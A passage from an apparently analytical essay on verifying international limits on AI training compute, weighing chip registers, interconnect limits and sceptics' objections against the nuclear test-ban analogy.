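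This works only if every chip is on the register and keeps a record that its owner cannot alter, and neither is true today. Scher's group expects that, until the technology matures, inspectors would have to watch the chips continuously on site or owners would have to switch them off. To make splitting harder, Scher and Thiergart suggest letting small groups of chips, perhaps 128, communicate quickly among themselves but only very slowly with the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Advances in training over slow links would make this restriction less effective.

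### Whether the analogy misleads

Some sceptics doubt that a treaty can control computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats Mueller's objection, that controlling AI would mean controlling computing in general, as the strongest sceptical position. It adds that within a decade monitors could lose the ability to detect large runs physically if distributed training continues to scale. If that happens, the history of the test ban is falsely reassuring, because it suggests that better instruments will gradually close the gap in detection.

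The objection is strong against using the test ban as a model, but weaker against Baker's proposal, which relies on accounting for specialised chips rather than on distant sensors. Muffled tests still offer a narrower lesson. When a rule depends on a single signal, evaders will reduce that signal, so monitors have to look for the extra work or equipment this requires, such as a tester's excavation or a developer's additional chips.

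That reply depends on specialised chips remaining necessary. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer hardware out of their analysis, and Baker assumes that it offers no loophole, so none of them answers Mueller if gaming computers become good enough for dangerous training. There would then be no short list of factories to watch. The nuclear precedent doesn't help here, because households have never been able to enrich uranium.
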